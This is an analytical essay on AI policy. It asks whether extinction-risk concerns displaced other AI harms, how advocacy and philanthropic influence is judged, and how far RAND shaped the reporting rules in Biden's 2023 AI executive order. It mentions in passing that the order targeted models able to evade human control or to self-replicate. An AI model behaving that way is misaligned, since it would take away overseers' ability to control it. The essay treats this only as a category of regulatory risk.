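Displacement is the claim that attention to extinction risk pushed other AI harms off the policy agenda. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems, made this argument in October 2023. She said that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing harms shifts resources and legislative attention away from the existing ones.

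A fall in the share of hearings devoted to AI's present harms does not prove that talk of extinction displaced them. Suppose Congress held ten hearings on present harms and none on extinction in one year, then 14 and six the next year as interest in AI grew. The share for present harms would have fallen from 100% to 70%, even though Congress held four more hearings on them. Displacement would have happened only if Congress would have held more than 14 without the talk of extinction.

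The claim that alarm about extinction takes hearing time from other dangers is plausible because committees hold a limited number of hearings. According to Ban and colleagues, committees now hear roughly a fifth as many witnesses as they did in the late 1970s. A committee that spends a day on one danger can't spend it on another. On the other hand, alarm about extinction may have persuaded Congress to hold AI hearings in place of hearings on unrelated subjects.

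### The 2023 executive order by subject

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a good test of whether concern about extinction displaced other AI issues, because it came at the height of the extinction debate, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement. If displacement had occurred, the order should have contained little on bias, jobs and privacy. The Institute for Human-Centered AI at Stanford University (HAI) split the order into 150 requirements, each a task for one or more federal agencies, and labeled them by subject. The table groups them by the order's sections.

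| Section of the order | Requirements | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and competition | 36 | 24% |
| The government's own use of AI | about 34 | 23% |
| Safety and security | 30 | 20% |
| Equity and civil rights | 14 | 9% |
| Workers | 6 | 4% |
| Consumers, privacy, international work and general principles | about 30 | 20% |

The figures for government use and for the last row are estimates based on the statement in Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) that safety, innovation and government use together make up around two-thirds of the requirements.

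The safety section covers more than extinction risk. Its requirements include Treasury advice to banks on cybersecurity, and four concern labeling or detecting AI-generated content. Stanford HAI classifies 23 of the section's 30 requirements as dealing with testing standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Those 23 make up 15% of all requirements in the order. Without the infrastructure and cybersecurity requirements, which address concerns governments had long before AI safety became a movement, 14 remain, the same number as in the civil rights section.

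The order had 21 requirements on hiring AI experts into the federal government, more than on any other subject, and another 11 on visas for skilled immigrants. From these counts alone, a reader would conclude that officials were mostly worried about a shortage of engineers.

The critics have a better case when the strength of the requirements is considered, since counts treat them all as equal. The safety section required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of tests for help with biological weapons and for "self-replication or propagation". Those reporting rules resemble proposals from RAND. Several of the civil rights requirements were much weaker. The order encouraged housing and consumer finance regulators to consider using their powers against biased lending models, and directed the attorney general to consider offering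 guidance to state and local prosecutors.

In Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, safety requirements were also more likely to have a fixed date (27 of 30) than those on civil rights (9 of 14) or workers (3 of 6). HAI's earlier research found that agencies verifiably carried out requirements with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than those without. So the order covered present harms at length but made fewer demands about them that agencies or companies would find hard to ignore.

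This could be displacement, but there are other explanations. A president can use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War national security law, to demand information from companies, but he has no equally quick tool against discrimination by private lenders. Independent regulators don't take direct orders from the White House, which is probably why the order only encouraged them. The equity agenda was also older than the extinction debate, and some of the October order's civil rights requirements built on a racial equity order that Biden had signed in February 2023. Buolamwini herself called the October order "quite comprehensive."

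President Trump rescinded the whole order on January 20, 2025, and the safety and civil rights requirements fell together.

### Hearings, forums and laws

The subjects of the hearings give critics less support. Three of the six Judiciary hearings dealt with general rules for AI, and the others dealt with journalism, election deepfakes and the accounts of company insiders. Extinction came up most at the second hearing, where Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified, but no hearing was devoted to it. The hearings Bloomberg Law counted in summer 2023 covered human rights, intellectual property and global competition, among other subjects.

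One of the nine Insight Forums was about catastrophic risk. Five dealt wholly or largely with more immediate concerns: the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The senators' roadmap then made its largest funding request, at least $32 billion a year, for AI research outside defense rather than for any of these concerns.

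Congress has passed few laws on AI's harms since 2023, and the best known addresses a harm that already exists. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. Congress has not required licensing or safety testing for advanced models. Even if longtermist groups took over the agenda in 2023, they won less from Congress than the campaigners against deepfake pornography did.

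Critics could answer that displacement would show up in the laws that failed. The most important candidate is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have barred companies from using personal data in discriminatory ways and required large ones to assess their algorithms. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The bill stalled before ChatGPT's release and months before the open letter calling for a pause, so talk of extinction can't have been the cause. The causes of later failures are less certain, but they may include some that fit the 2022 bill, such as disagreement over whether federal law should override state privacy laws.

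The best evidence for displacement comes from Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control. Only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that they did not mean to minimize those harms and that existing national and international processes could address them better. This is a reasonable argument for a summit, since a single country can regulate biased hiring software but can't stop a dangerous model built abroad. But over the two days, the heads of government and companies still spent most of their discussions of risk on the dangers that longtermists emphasize.

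The other side also continued to receive funding. The same week, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy. That August, the Ford Foundation had given Buolamwini's organization $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then.

### Surveys on distraction

Displacement could also work through public opinion, if frightening stories about extinction made voters care less about bias or lost jobs and their representatives noticed. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such stories make people less worried about immediate harms, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read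 about its immediate harms, and others about its benefits, before reporting how worried they were about various dangers.

Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The design is strong because the researchers registered their plans in advance and assigned the headlines at random, so the groups should have differed only in what they read. Emma Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

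Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. They had little reason to exaggerate the failure of existential risk messages, because campaigners want to know which messages work. If messages about extinction move the public so little, they are unlikely to have displaced voters' other worries.

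Neither study shows what happens in a legislature. A survey respondent can say she is very worried about both extinction and bias, because her answer to one question doesn't limit her answer to the other. A committee chair has a fixed number of hearing days and a few aides who work on technology, so she can care about both dangers and still give all of the staff time to one. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while senators and their aides spend months with the same advisers, lobbyists and constituents.

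Politicians also face different pressures than the public does. A senator may still worry about biased hiring software but choose to lead on catastrophic risk because nobody else has taken up the subject, or because it divides her party less. Venkatasubramanian's fear about who would hold Congress's attention concerned this kind of choice. To test it, a researcher could brief randomly chosen congressional aides on either catastrophic or present risks, then ask them to divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI's harms. Since the aides couldn't give every subject more time, their answers would show any trade-off.

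## Who claims credit and who is given it

Witness lists and staff rosters record who had access to policymakers. To find out whether that access changed anything, researchers, donors and journalists usually have to ask someone. Political scientists call influence reported this way attributed influence, and its reliability depends on who is asked. A historian writing decades later has read the files and gains little by favoring one lobby over another, but may never hear about a phone call. A congressional aide may remember the call but would rather the senator got the credit. The group itself knows its own efforts best, but it often doesn't know what officials were already planning, and its next grant may depend on what it says.

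### What historians credit

For *Interest group influence on US policy change* (2012), Matt Grossmann, a political scientist at Michigan State University, gathered 268 books and articles by historians. Each covered at least ten years of policy in one of 14 domestic areas between 1945 and 2004. His assistants listed every law, executive order, agency rule and court ruling that the historians considered significant and tried to explain, 790 in all. For each explanation, the assistants answered 61 questions, 13 of them about interest groups. Assistants who read the same book agreed on more than 95% of the answers.

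Historians gave interest groups at least part of the credit for 385 of the 790 changes, or 49%. The share was 55% for acts of Congress and 37% for court rulings. It exceeded two thirds in environmental policy and civil rights. In most areas historians credited advocacy organizations more often than companies, but in science and technology they more often credited companies and their trade associations.

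The historians named 299 groups. In *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), Grossmann reported that fewer than 10% of them were involved in three or more policy changes. The best predictors of a high rank were a group's years in Washington and number of staff lobbyists, rather than its campaign contributions or use of lobbying firms. The Daily Caller News Foundation listed the AFL-CIO, the NAACP, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and the American Civil Liberties Union as the leaders.

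More than 90% of the groups historians named were credited with one or two significant policy changes over sixty years, which is a discouraging base rate for young nonprofits. CSET opened only in 2019, so a claim that it had already changed several major policies would place it among the top tenth of those groups. But Grossmann left out defense, trade and foreign affairs, which include export controls, and groups may find it easier or harder to change policy in those areas.

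The 49% figure also has limits. Grossmann counted a group as relevant if any one historian credited it, even if others writing about the same law did not. And because he started from changes that happened, his figures can't show how often campaigns fail, or how often groups stop a change. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), he contrasted his results with a statistical study in which the views of business groups predicted policy better than those of advocacy groups and unions. On average, the groups in that study opposed 94 policy changes and favored 54. They got their way 74% of the time when opposing a change but barely half the time when favoring one. Historians tend to write about the people who got something passed, so they may overlook a company that quietly prevented a change.

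### What experts think of AI companies

Historians have not yet had time to write about AI policy, so researchers have to ask people who are still involved. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about how AI companies try to influence American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. One was with a congressional staffer, one with a former staffer and five with academics and other researchers. The other ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei, the lead author, showed the interviewees a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

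Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Companies' influence over academics came up in ten, and companies withholding or selecting information in nine. Most interviewees nonetheless did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, so it would be hard to agree on the benchmark that a charge of capture requires. Most feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules to gain an edge over competitors, which was Raji's worry about licensing.

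These counts measure which kinds of influence informed people think of when they look at a list, not what that influence achieved. Wei also asked only about industry. If he had shown the same people the same table and asked about foundations, many would probably have recognized some of the methods, since Open Philanthropy also funds university centers and think tanks. The former congressional staffer said that companies can support academics who already share their views, "rather than paying them to change their view". Foundations can do the same, and their money then spreads opinions the academics would have held anyway. The same staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes extreme regulation less likely. If so, a fellow funded by a donor worried about AI could make an office more cautious about strict rules.

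It also matters that Wei, one of the researchers, was a fellow at RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and the researchers published their questions and described each interviewee's role. But a skeptic could reasonably ask for people with no tie to either side to run a matching study of philanthropic influence.

### How funders judge their own grants

In its 2020 review of its AI governance grants, Open Philanthropy explained what the money was for but did not try to measure what it had changed. It listed some work, not all of it by grantees, that it said had probably improved the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI, and added in a footnote that the improvement was presumably very small in each case.

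The review judged grants by their expected value. For example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. These estimates help a funder choose between grants, but they are hard to check afterward, because a grant that achieved nothing may still have been a good choice.

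Open Philanthropy expects most of its benefit to come from a few great successes. Its model is the Nunn-Lugar program, which followed a foundation-funded study of the Soviet arsenal. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged the meeting at which Ash Carter briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar. Carter and three Senate aides stayed behind to draft the legislation, and Nunn recalled building a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. By 2013 the program had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

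The evidence for the study's influence is unusually good because of who supplied it. The study was meant to persuade Nunn, who had little to gain by praising it four years later. Carter had reason to claim the idea as his own, but he acknowledged that the senators already had a similar plan. Their accounts suggest that the study sped up and shaped a law that its sponsors already wanted. But the program is famous because it succeeded, so a donor deciding whether to copy the approach would also need to know how many foundation task forces wrote reports that no senator acted on.

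Founders Pledge's case for Horizon rests on interviews with several current and former fellows, all of whom had benefited from the program, and with others in Washington policy circles. The interviewees praised Horizon's ability to secure good placements. Founders Pledge also told donors that more money could increase Horizon's impact without necessarily displacing other funders, but offered no evidence of this. It rightly did not claim that any fellow had changed a law, since there was so little evidence on that point.

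### The UK parliamentary group's scorecard

Founders Pledge also evaluated the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British legislators with no official powers. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, used to recommend the group based on that evaluation. Cambridge students set the group up in 2017, and two longtermist funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for its small staff. In their first report to donors, *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, written under the forum name weeatquince (2020), the staff admitted that they could not tell whether "we have done a good job or just been lucky". Parliament approved their request for a committee on how Britain prepares for future risks just as they finished writing the report.

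Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, were more confident. They had spent £63,500 over 13 months and claimed two policy changes. Counting the committee as well, they put this at roughly one major success per £35,000. For each change, they estimated the chance that it would not have happened without them. In December 2025, Sam Hilton, who had run the staff, followed up on the claims.

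| Policy | Group's estimate that it would not have happened otherwise | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish plan for a commissioner for future generations | 95% | No commissioner, and a law creating one somewhat unlikely |
| UK government's promise to review how it assesses risks | 67% | Some improvement, but no transformation |
| UK Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill | None (presented as a campaign with momentum) | Not law |

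The group's cost per success rises when its own estimates are applied. Its estimates of 95% and 67% add up to 1.62 expected changes, at about £39,000 each. If the Scottish plan comes to nothing, the group will have spent £63,500 on 0.67 expected changes, or about £95,000 per change, and the remaining change is modest.

The reasoning behind the 67% is the best part of the report. Before Hilton wrote his paper on risk management, the staff would have put the chance of the government reviewing its methods without it at under 10%. Afterward they raised that to a third, because the paper had succeeded so easily that officials might already have been planning a review. The staff had also advised other campaigners to seek changes they were likely to win. That is a good way to collect successes, but some of those changes would have happened without a campaign.

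The Bill would have created a UK commissioner for future generations and required ministers to publish the long-term effects of any change in policy, spending or taxation. It took up about a quarter of staff time, twice as much as the paper on risk. Sixty-six members of Parliament from eight parties had taken part in meetings about it by June 2021, and the staff counted 266 media pieces about a report promoting long-term thinking. But the government had said in March 2020 that it could not support the Bill as it stood. The staff noted that private members' bills like this one are mostly campaigning devices and rarely become law. Hilton's 2025 review lists the Bill among the group's projects but not among its achievements.

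The group also surveyed its contacts outside Parliament, and everyone who answered agreed that it had helped their work. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that about 11 people answered.

Hilton concluded that a government commitment is not yet a policy change, and that impact reports in effective altruism often present meetings and press mentions as impact. The group lost its place on Parliament's register in March 2024, after its only employee left for the United States because of a family emergency, and it resumed events in November 2025. Hilton found that other organizations had continued some of the work while the group had no staff, which is good for the policies but makes it harder to believe that the group had been indispensable.

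### Thirty billion dollars for pandemics

Guarding Against Pandemics, a Washington group that Sam Bankman-Fried funded and his brother Gabe directed, had a verifiable goal. According to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the group, it existed to support President Biden's proposal to spend $30 billion on preventing future pandemics. That money would have made up less than 1% of a $3.5 trillion spending bill.

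Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* reported in August 2021 that congressional Democrats were considering cutting the proposed pandemic preparedness funding by $25 billion. Institute for Progress' *Preventing pandemics requires funding* found only $2.7 billion for pandemic preparation in the resulting bill, the Build Back Better Act, or 9% of the original proposal. Senator Joe Manchin then sank the bill, so that money never arrived. Theodore Schleifer of Puck, quoted by Election Law Blog, wrote in 2022 that the brothers' effort had "basically failed to date".

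Congress passed something smaller. The 2023 budget included parts of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a bipartisan bill, that created a permanent White House office to coordinate pandemic policy (Healio, *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic*, 2024). The spending package that Axios described in March 2024 added $65 million for developing vaccines and treatments, $15 million for the national stockpile and $10 million for supply chains. These increases total $90 million, or 0.3% of $30 billion, and the same package took back $4.3 billion of unspent COVID money. By then Bankman-Fried's exchange had been bankrupt for more than a year, so his group could hardly claim credit for the increases.

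The failure doesn't prove that the group had no influence, because Congress might have put even less than $2.7 billion in the bill without it. But the White House had itself proposed the money, and other organizations, including the Big Cities Health Coalition (*Coalition Strongly Supports Comprehensive Funding for Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*), were also pressing Congress to pay for preparedness. The American Prospect explained that pandemic prevention had no voters behind it, so it was among the first things cut when a bill had to shrink. Bankman-Fried's money could pay for lobbyists, but it had not built voter support by the time Democrats were deciding what to cut.

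### Why the accounts disagree

Groups describe themselves differently to different audiences. Brian and Hilton told donors what each policy success had cost, and in the same report said that their organization was "not a lobby group" and that its impact came through parliamentarians. Both statements can be true, but donors will notice the cost figures and legislators the disclaimer. American charities also have reason to be modest in public because the law limits their lobbying. Officials prefer to present decisions as their own, as some Senate offices did when describing their Horizon fellows.

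Opponents have an incentive to exaggerate these organizations' influence, because a powerful enemy helps them raise money and explain defeats. A company that opposes a rule would also rather argue against a billionaire than against the rule. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of regulatory capture accusations that serve the accuser's interests, such as those from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 the firm said it would fund candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation.

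Reports to donors and hostile exposés therefore both tend to overstate a group's influence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Often they share one source, since a journalist may be quoting the group's boast to its donors.

### Which claims deserve weight

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a policy analyst who had worked for a large foundation, argued in a 2011 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that no single organization is ever responsible for a successful campaign. They compared the campaign for health care reform, which became law in 2010, with the campaign to limit carbon emissions, which never reached the Senate floor. Both had large coalitions, a lot of money and years of preparation, and the difference in outcomes may have been mostly luck. An evaluator who studied only the health campaign might have recommended tactics that had just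 failed on climate.

They advised funders to judge organizations rather than single campaigns, to look at all their grants together, and to wait as long as possible, because later governments can undo a reform. By that standard, Hilton's return visit after five years is better evidence than the original scorecard, and the global reach of 92 million that the staff claimed for the 266 media pieces is very weak evidence. They also recommended finding out which groups others in the field trust, but warned that rivals for the same money may judge too harshly and friends too kindly. Overly kind judgments are likely in a movement whose donors, grantees and evaluators know one another. Brian and Hilton cited a favorable independent assessment of their group by a member of the effective altruism community.

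Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Carter gave up some credit for the Nunn-Lugar law, and Brian and Hilton rated their part in the United Nations' new commitments to future generations as negligible. Specific evidence from officials also deserves more weight. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, told the group privately in November 2020 that it would review its methods for assessing risk, four months before the government said so publicly, so officials were dealing with the group before the decision became public. The thank-you letter that the deputy national security adviser sent Hilton is weaker evidence, since officials thank many people.

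Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who uses long experience of a place to weigh unreliable sources against each other. This kind of judgment may be the best a foundation can do when it decides whom to fund. It helps less with a public accusation of capture, because the foundation's officers have a stake in the answer and outsiders cannot check their judgment, so skeptics need drafts, dates and the wording of a particular rule.

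## RAND and the reporting rules in Biden's AI executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It is one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare a longtermist-funded organization's requests with a legal text line by line. Staff at the RAND Corporation, which had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, proposed rules for the most powerful AI models, testified in favor of them and helped draft the order. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz compared RAND's testimony with the order and concluded that RAND got everything it had asked for.

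### What companies had to report

Under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building, or intended to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Each company had to report:

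- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the models' weights, meaning the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The rules did not require companies to pass any test, or to get permission before training or releasing a model.

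Biden based the duties on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information from companies. He used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The order used computation as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters whose machines sat in one data center, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in 1,000,000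 seconds, or about 12 days.

### From proposal to order

Matheny, RAND's president, had come from the White House in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), and Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had also worked there.

On March 8, 2023, Matheny told senators that AI came from companies often outside the government's national security frameworks (Matheny, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). In April he warned another panel of lawmakers that large models could help develop very capable cyber and biological weapons (FCW, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, 2023).

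On April 19, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations that eBay's founder had set up. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that he claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it wasn't a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan was not final.

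An unsigned, undated document called *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* resembles that plan. It proposes licenses for assembling more than about 1,000 advanced chips, for very large training runs, and for releasing a finished model. The threats it lists include "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived", and Alstott used the same words in testimony that September. So the two texts are closely related, but the document may not be the one he circulated.

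Whoever wrote the document suggested using a section of the Defense Production Act to make companies report powerful hardware, "and perhaps also" the training of powerful models, and called this a novel but credible use of the law. Biden's order later used the Act to require both kinds of reporting.

In June, Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. On July 21, the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had promised to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. The promises were voluntary, but they covered much of what the order later made companies report.

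Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19 and made six recommendations. Three days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* that officials were considering the cloud rule for an upcoming order. The officials are unlikely to have heard the idea at the hearing and drafted a rule by the end of the week. If RAND's staff influenced the rule, they probably did so earlier and in private.

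### What RAND confirmed and denied

In December 2023 Politico published *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized its findings in a September letter to Matheny. He wrote that Politico had reported that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz considered an attempt to downplay it.

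In all of these accounts, RAND sent the White House proposals for parts of the order. This is safe to accept because RAND had reason by then to minimize its role. The accounts differ on how much of the final wording came from RAND, and only the drafts could settle this. Cruz asked RAND for documents, a detailed explanation of its role and the names of everyone there who had advised the government on the order.

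Another RAND researcher, Sella Nevo, directs RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological and other emerging threats and has received money from Open Philanthropy. He told VentureBeat that the center had not been directly involved in the executive order or even aware of it, and that its work had not affected the security rules. He pointed out that his team published its report on protecting model weights months after companies had promised to protect them. But he thought the center's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. The biological provisions are a plausible candidate, since the center has worked on screening DNA orders, which the executive order also covers.

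Nevo objected to Politico's tone, saying that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. RAND runs four research centers for the federal government, so an official who wanted help drafting a rule on AI and weapons might well have called RAND even if Open Philanthropy had never funded it. Matheny's March testimony came before Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants, and Alstott sent his plan in the same month as the first of them. The grants may have let RAND do more of this work, but they were not the source of Matheny's and Alstott's contacts or, it seems, their views.

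Cruz saw a conflict of interest because Matheny was one of five trustees who could choose part of Anthropic's board. RAND said that he was financially disinterested and that it had reviewed the post for conflicts. Matheny was a trustee while the White House was drafting the order, which is a fair reason for scrutiny. But Cruz described him as a current trustee in September 2024, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

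### The six recommendations

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations from a RAND official's testimony. In a footnote, he identified the official as Alstott, who testified at the September 19 hearing. The recommendations appear in Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. The table compares them with section 4 of the order, where Cruz thought RAND had been most influential, and notes what was already under way before Alstott testified.

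| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Adopted? | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and identify customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters and proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers; set no security standard | Partly | Yes: a 2021 order on foreign cloud customers |
| Make developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Made developers report their protections; set no minimum | Partly | Yes: company promises in July |
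| Have independent assessors review models before training, during it and before release, with unsafe models held back | Made developers report test results; gave nobody the power to hold a model back | Partly | Yes, for testing: company promises in July |
| Create a safe harbor where companies and government can share safety problems | No safe harbor | No | Partly: company promises in July to share information |
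| Require sellers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines to check who their customers are | Encouraged sellers to screen customers; told agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from sellers that comply | Partly | Yes: federal guidance since 2010 |
| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening on the same terms; set no length | Partly | Yes: federal guidance since 2010 |

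Section 4 therefore adopted five of the six recommendations in part and the sixth not at all. Cruz's claim is wrong if "captures" means that the order did what Alstott asked, but defensible if it means that the order dealt with the same subjects, except for the safe harbor, which is missing from section 4.

In most rows, Alstott asked for a requirement, and the order only required a report or encouraged the practice. The difference was largest for independent assessment. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, which cannot go ahead without the agency's approval. Under the order, a company that found its model could help with biological weapons had to tell the government but could still release the model.

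The comparison also weakens the rest of Cruz's argument. None of the six recommendations concerns speech, though he presented the order as a plan to control it. He wrote that the order would protect powerful, established AI companies, but the reporting duties fell on companies with the largest models and clusters. A start-up training a much smaller model had nothing to report, unless it used mainly biological data.

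### The odds of six matches

Even six full matches would prove little without an estimate of how likely each provision was without RAND. If each of Alstott's six recommendations had an independent 50% chance of getting into the order anyway, the chance of all six getting in would be 0.5⁶, or about 2%, and a full set of matches would be strong evidence that RAND had made a difference. But if each was already 90% likely because other people wanted it too, the chance would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and Cruz would probably have found six matches even if nobody at RAND had contacted the White House.

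The table adds two variations. One counts five or more matches, since the order took up five of the subjects. The other assumes the recommendations come in three pairs that succeed or fail together. Alstott's two requests on synthetic DNA are an obvious pair, because an official who wanted one probably wanted the other.

| Chance of each provision without RAND | All six match | At least five match | All six match, if they come in linked pairs |
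|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 11% | 13% |
| 70% | 12% | 42% | 34% |
| 90% | 53% | 89% | 73% |

How much a match should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was without RAND. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that RAND was responsible for these provisions and that it made no difference, and assumes that RAND's responsibility would have guaranteed six matches. If each match had a 50% chance of occurring without RAND, six matches should raise her confidence that RAND was responsible from 50% to 98%. If each had a 90% chance, they should raise it only to 65%.

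Alstott may also have known what was in the draft. If RAND was already helping the White House in September, some of his recommendations may have described provisions that officials had already decided to include. Those recommendations would then almost certainly match the order, no matter who first thought of them.

### Other sources of the idea

Judging RAND's influence requires knowing who else wanted the same rules before October 2023. The cloud provision has the clearest history. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules for checking the identities of foreign cloud customers. Biden's order cites Trump's and borrows its definitions. Commerce was already responsible for such a rule before Matheny or Alstott worked at RAND, and Biden mainly added the reports on training large models.

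Matsakis noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had also proposed making cloud providers collect information about their customers, and she took the news as a sign that Sam Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were having a big impact in Washington. She also said the rule would be a win for RAND. Three months later, Politico's story centered on RAND. Both reporters could show that an organization had asked for the rule and that the White House had adopted it, but this doesn't establish whose request was necessary.

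According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Smith soon echoed Altman's call for licensing. That call went further than anything the order eventually required.

Researchers had proposed the reporting rule in nearly the form it took. The Centre for the Governance of AI advised the White House science office that developers should have to report training runs above a certain threshold (GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*). GovAI (2023) also co-signed advice to the British government to require such reports and possibly licenses later. In October, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) proposed that cloud providers check their customers above a threshold that the government would keep adjusting. They wanted to solve a problem Matsakis had raised, that better algorithms keep reducing the computation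 a powerful model needs. The order required Commerce to update its thresholds as necessary.

Some of these sources aren't independent of Open Philanthropy, which funds GovAI, where Heim worked. Because of that funding, Open Philanthropy may have influenced the order more than RAND did. GovAI would have argued for reporting even if RAND hadn't.

There was also broad demand for some kind of rule. *AI Regulation*, an essay from Stanford, found that calls to regulate AI came from many different ideas of harm and market failure. Some of the university and think tank experts who wrote a July 2023 white paper on the most capable models also published an article in Lawfare. The White House was likely to do something about powerful models in 2023, but it was less certain to choose mandatory reports, the Defense Production Act and a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

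The figure of 10²⁶ operations is the most specific link between Alstott's testimony and the order. He suggested it as a threshold for security rules, and 41 days later Biden used it as a threshold for reporting. But a drafter who wanted a round number would have had few choices. Alstott described 10²⁶ as several times more than any earlier model had used, so a limit of 10²⁵ would have covered models already on the market, while 10²⁷ would have been dozens of times beyond them. The licensing document had used a different unit, setting its threshold at 10²⁷ "bit operations". If one calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, which is also just above what the largest models of the time had used.

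The order's other numbers do not come from the testimony. Alstott gave no separate limit for biological models, and he suggested that companies report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would have reached the order's limit. A company could therefore have built a cluster several times larger than Alstott's threshold without having to report it.

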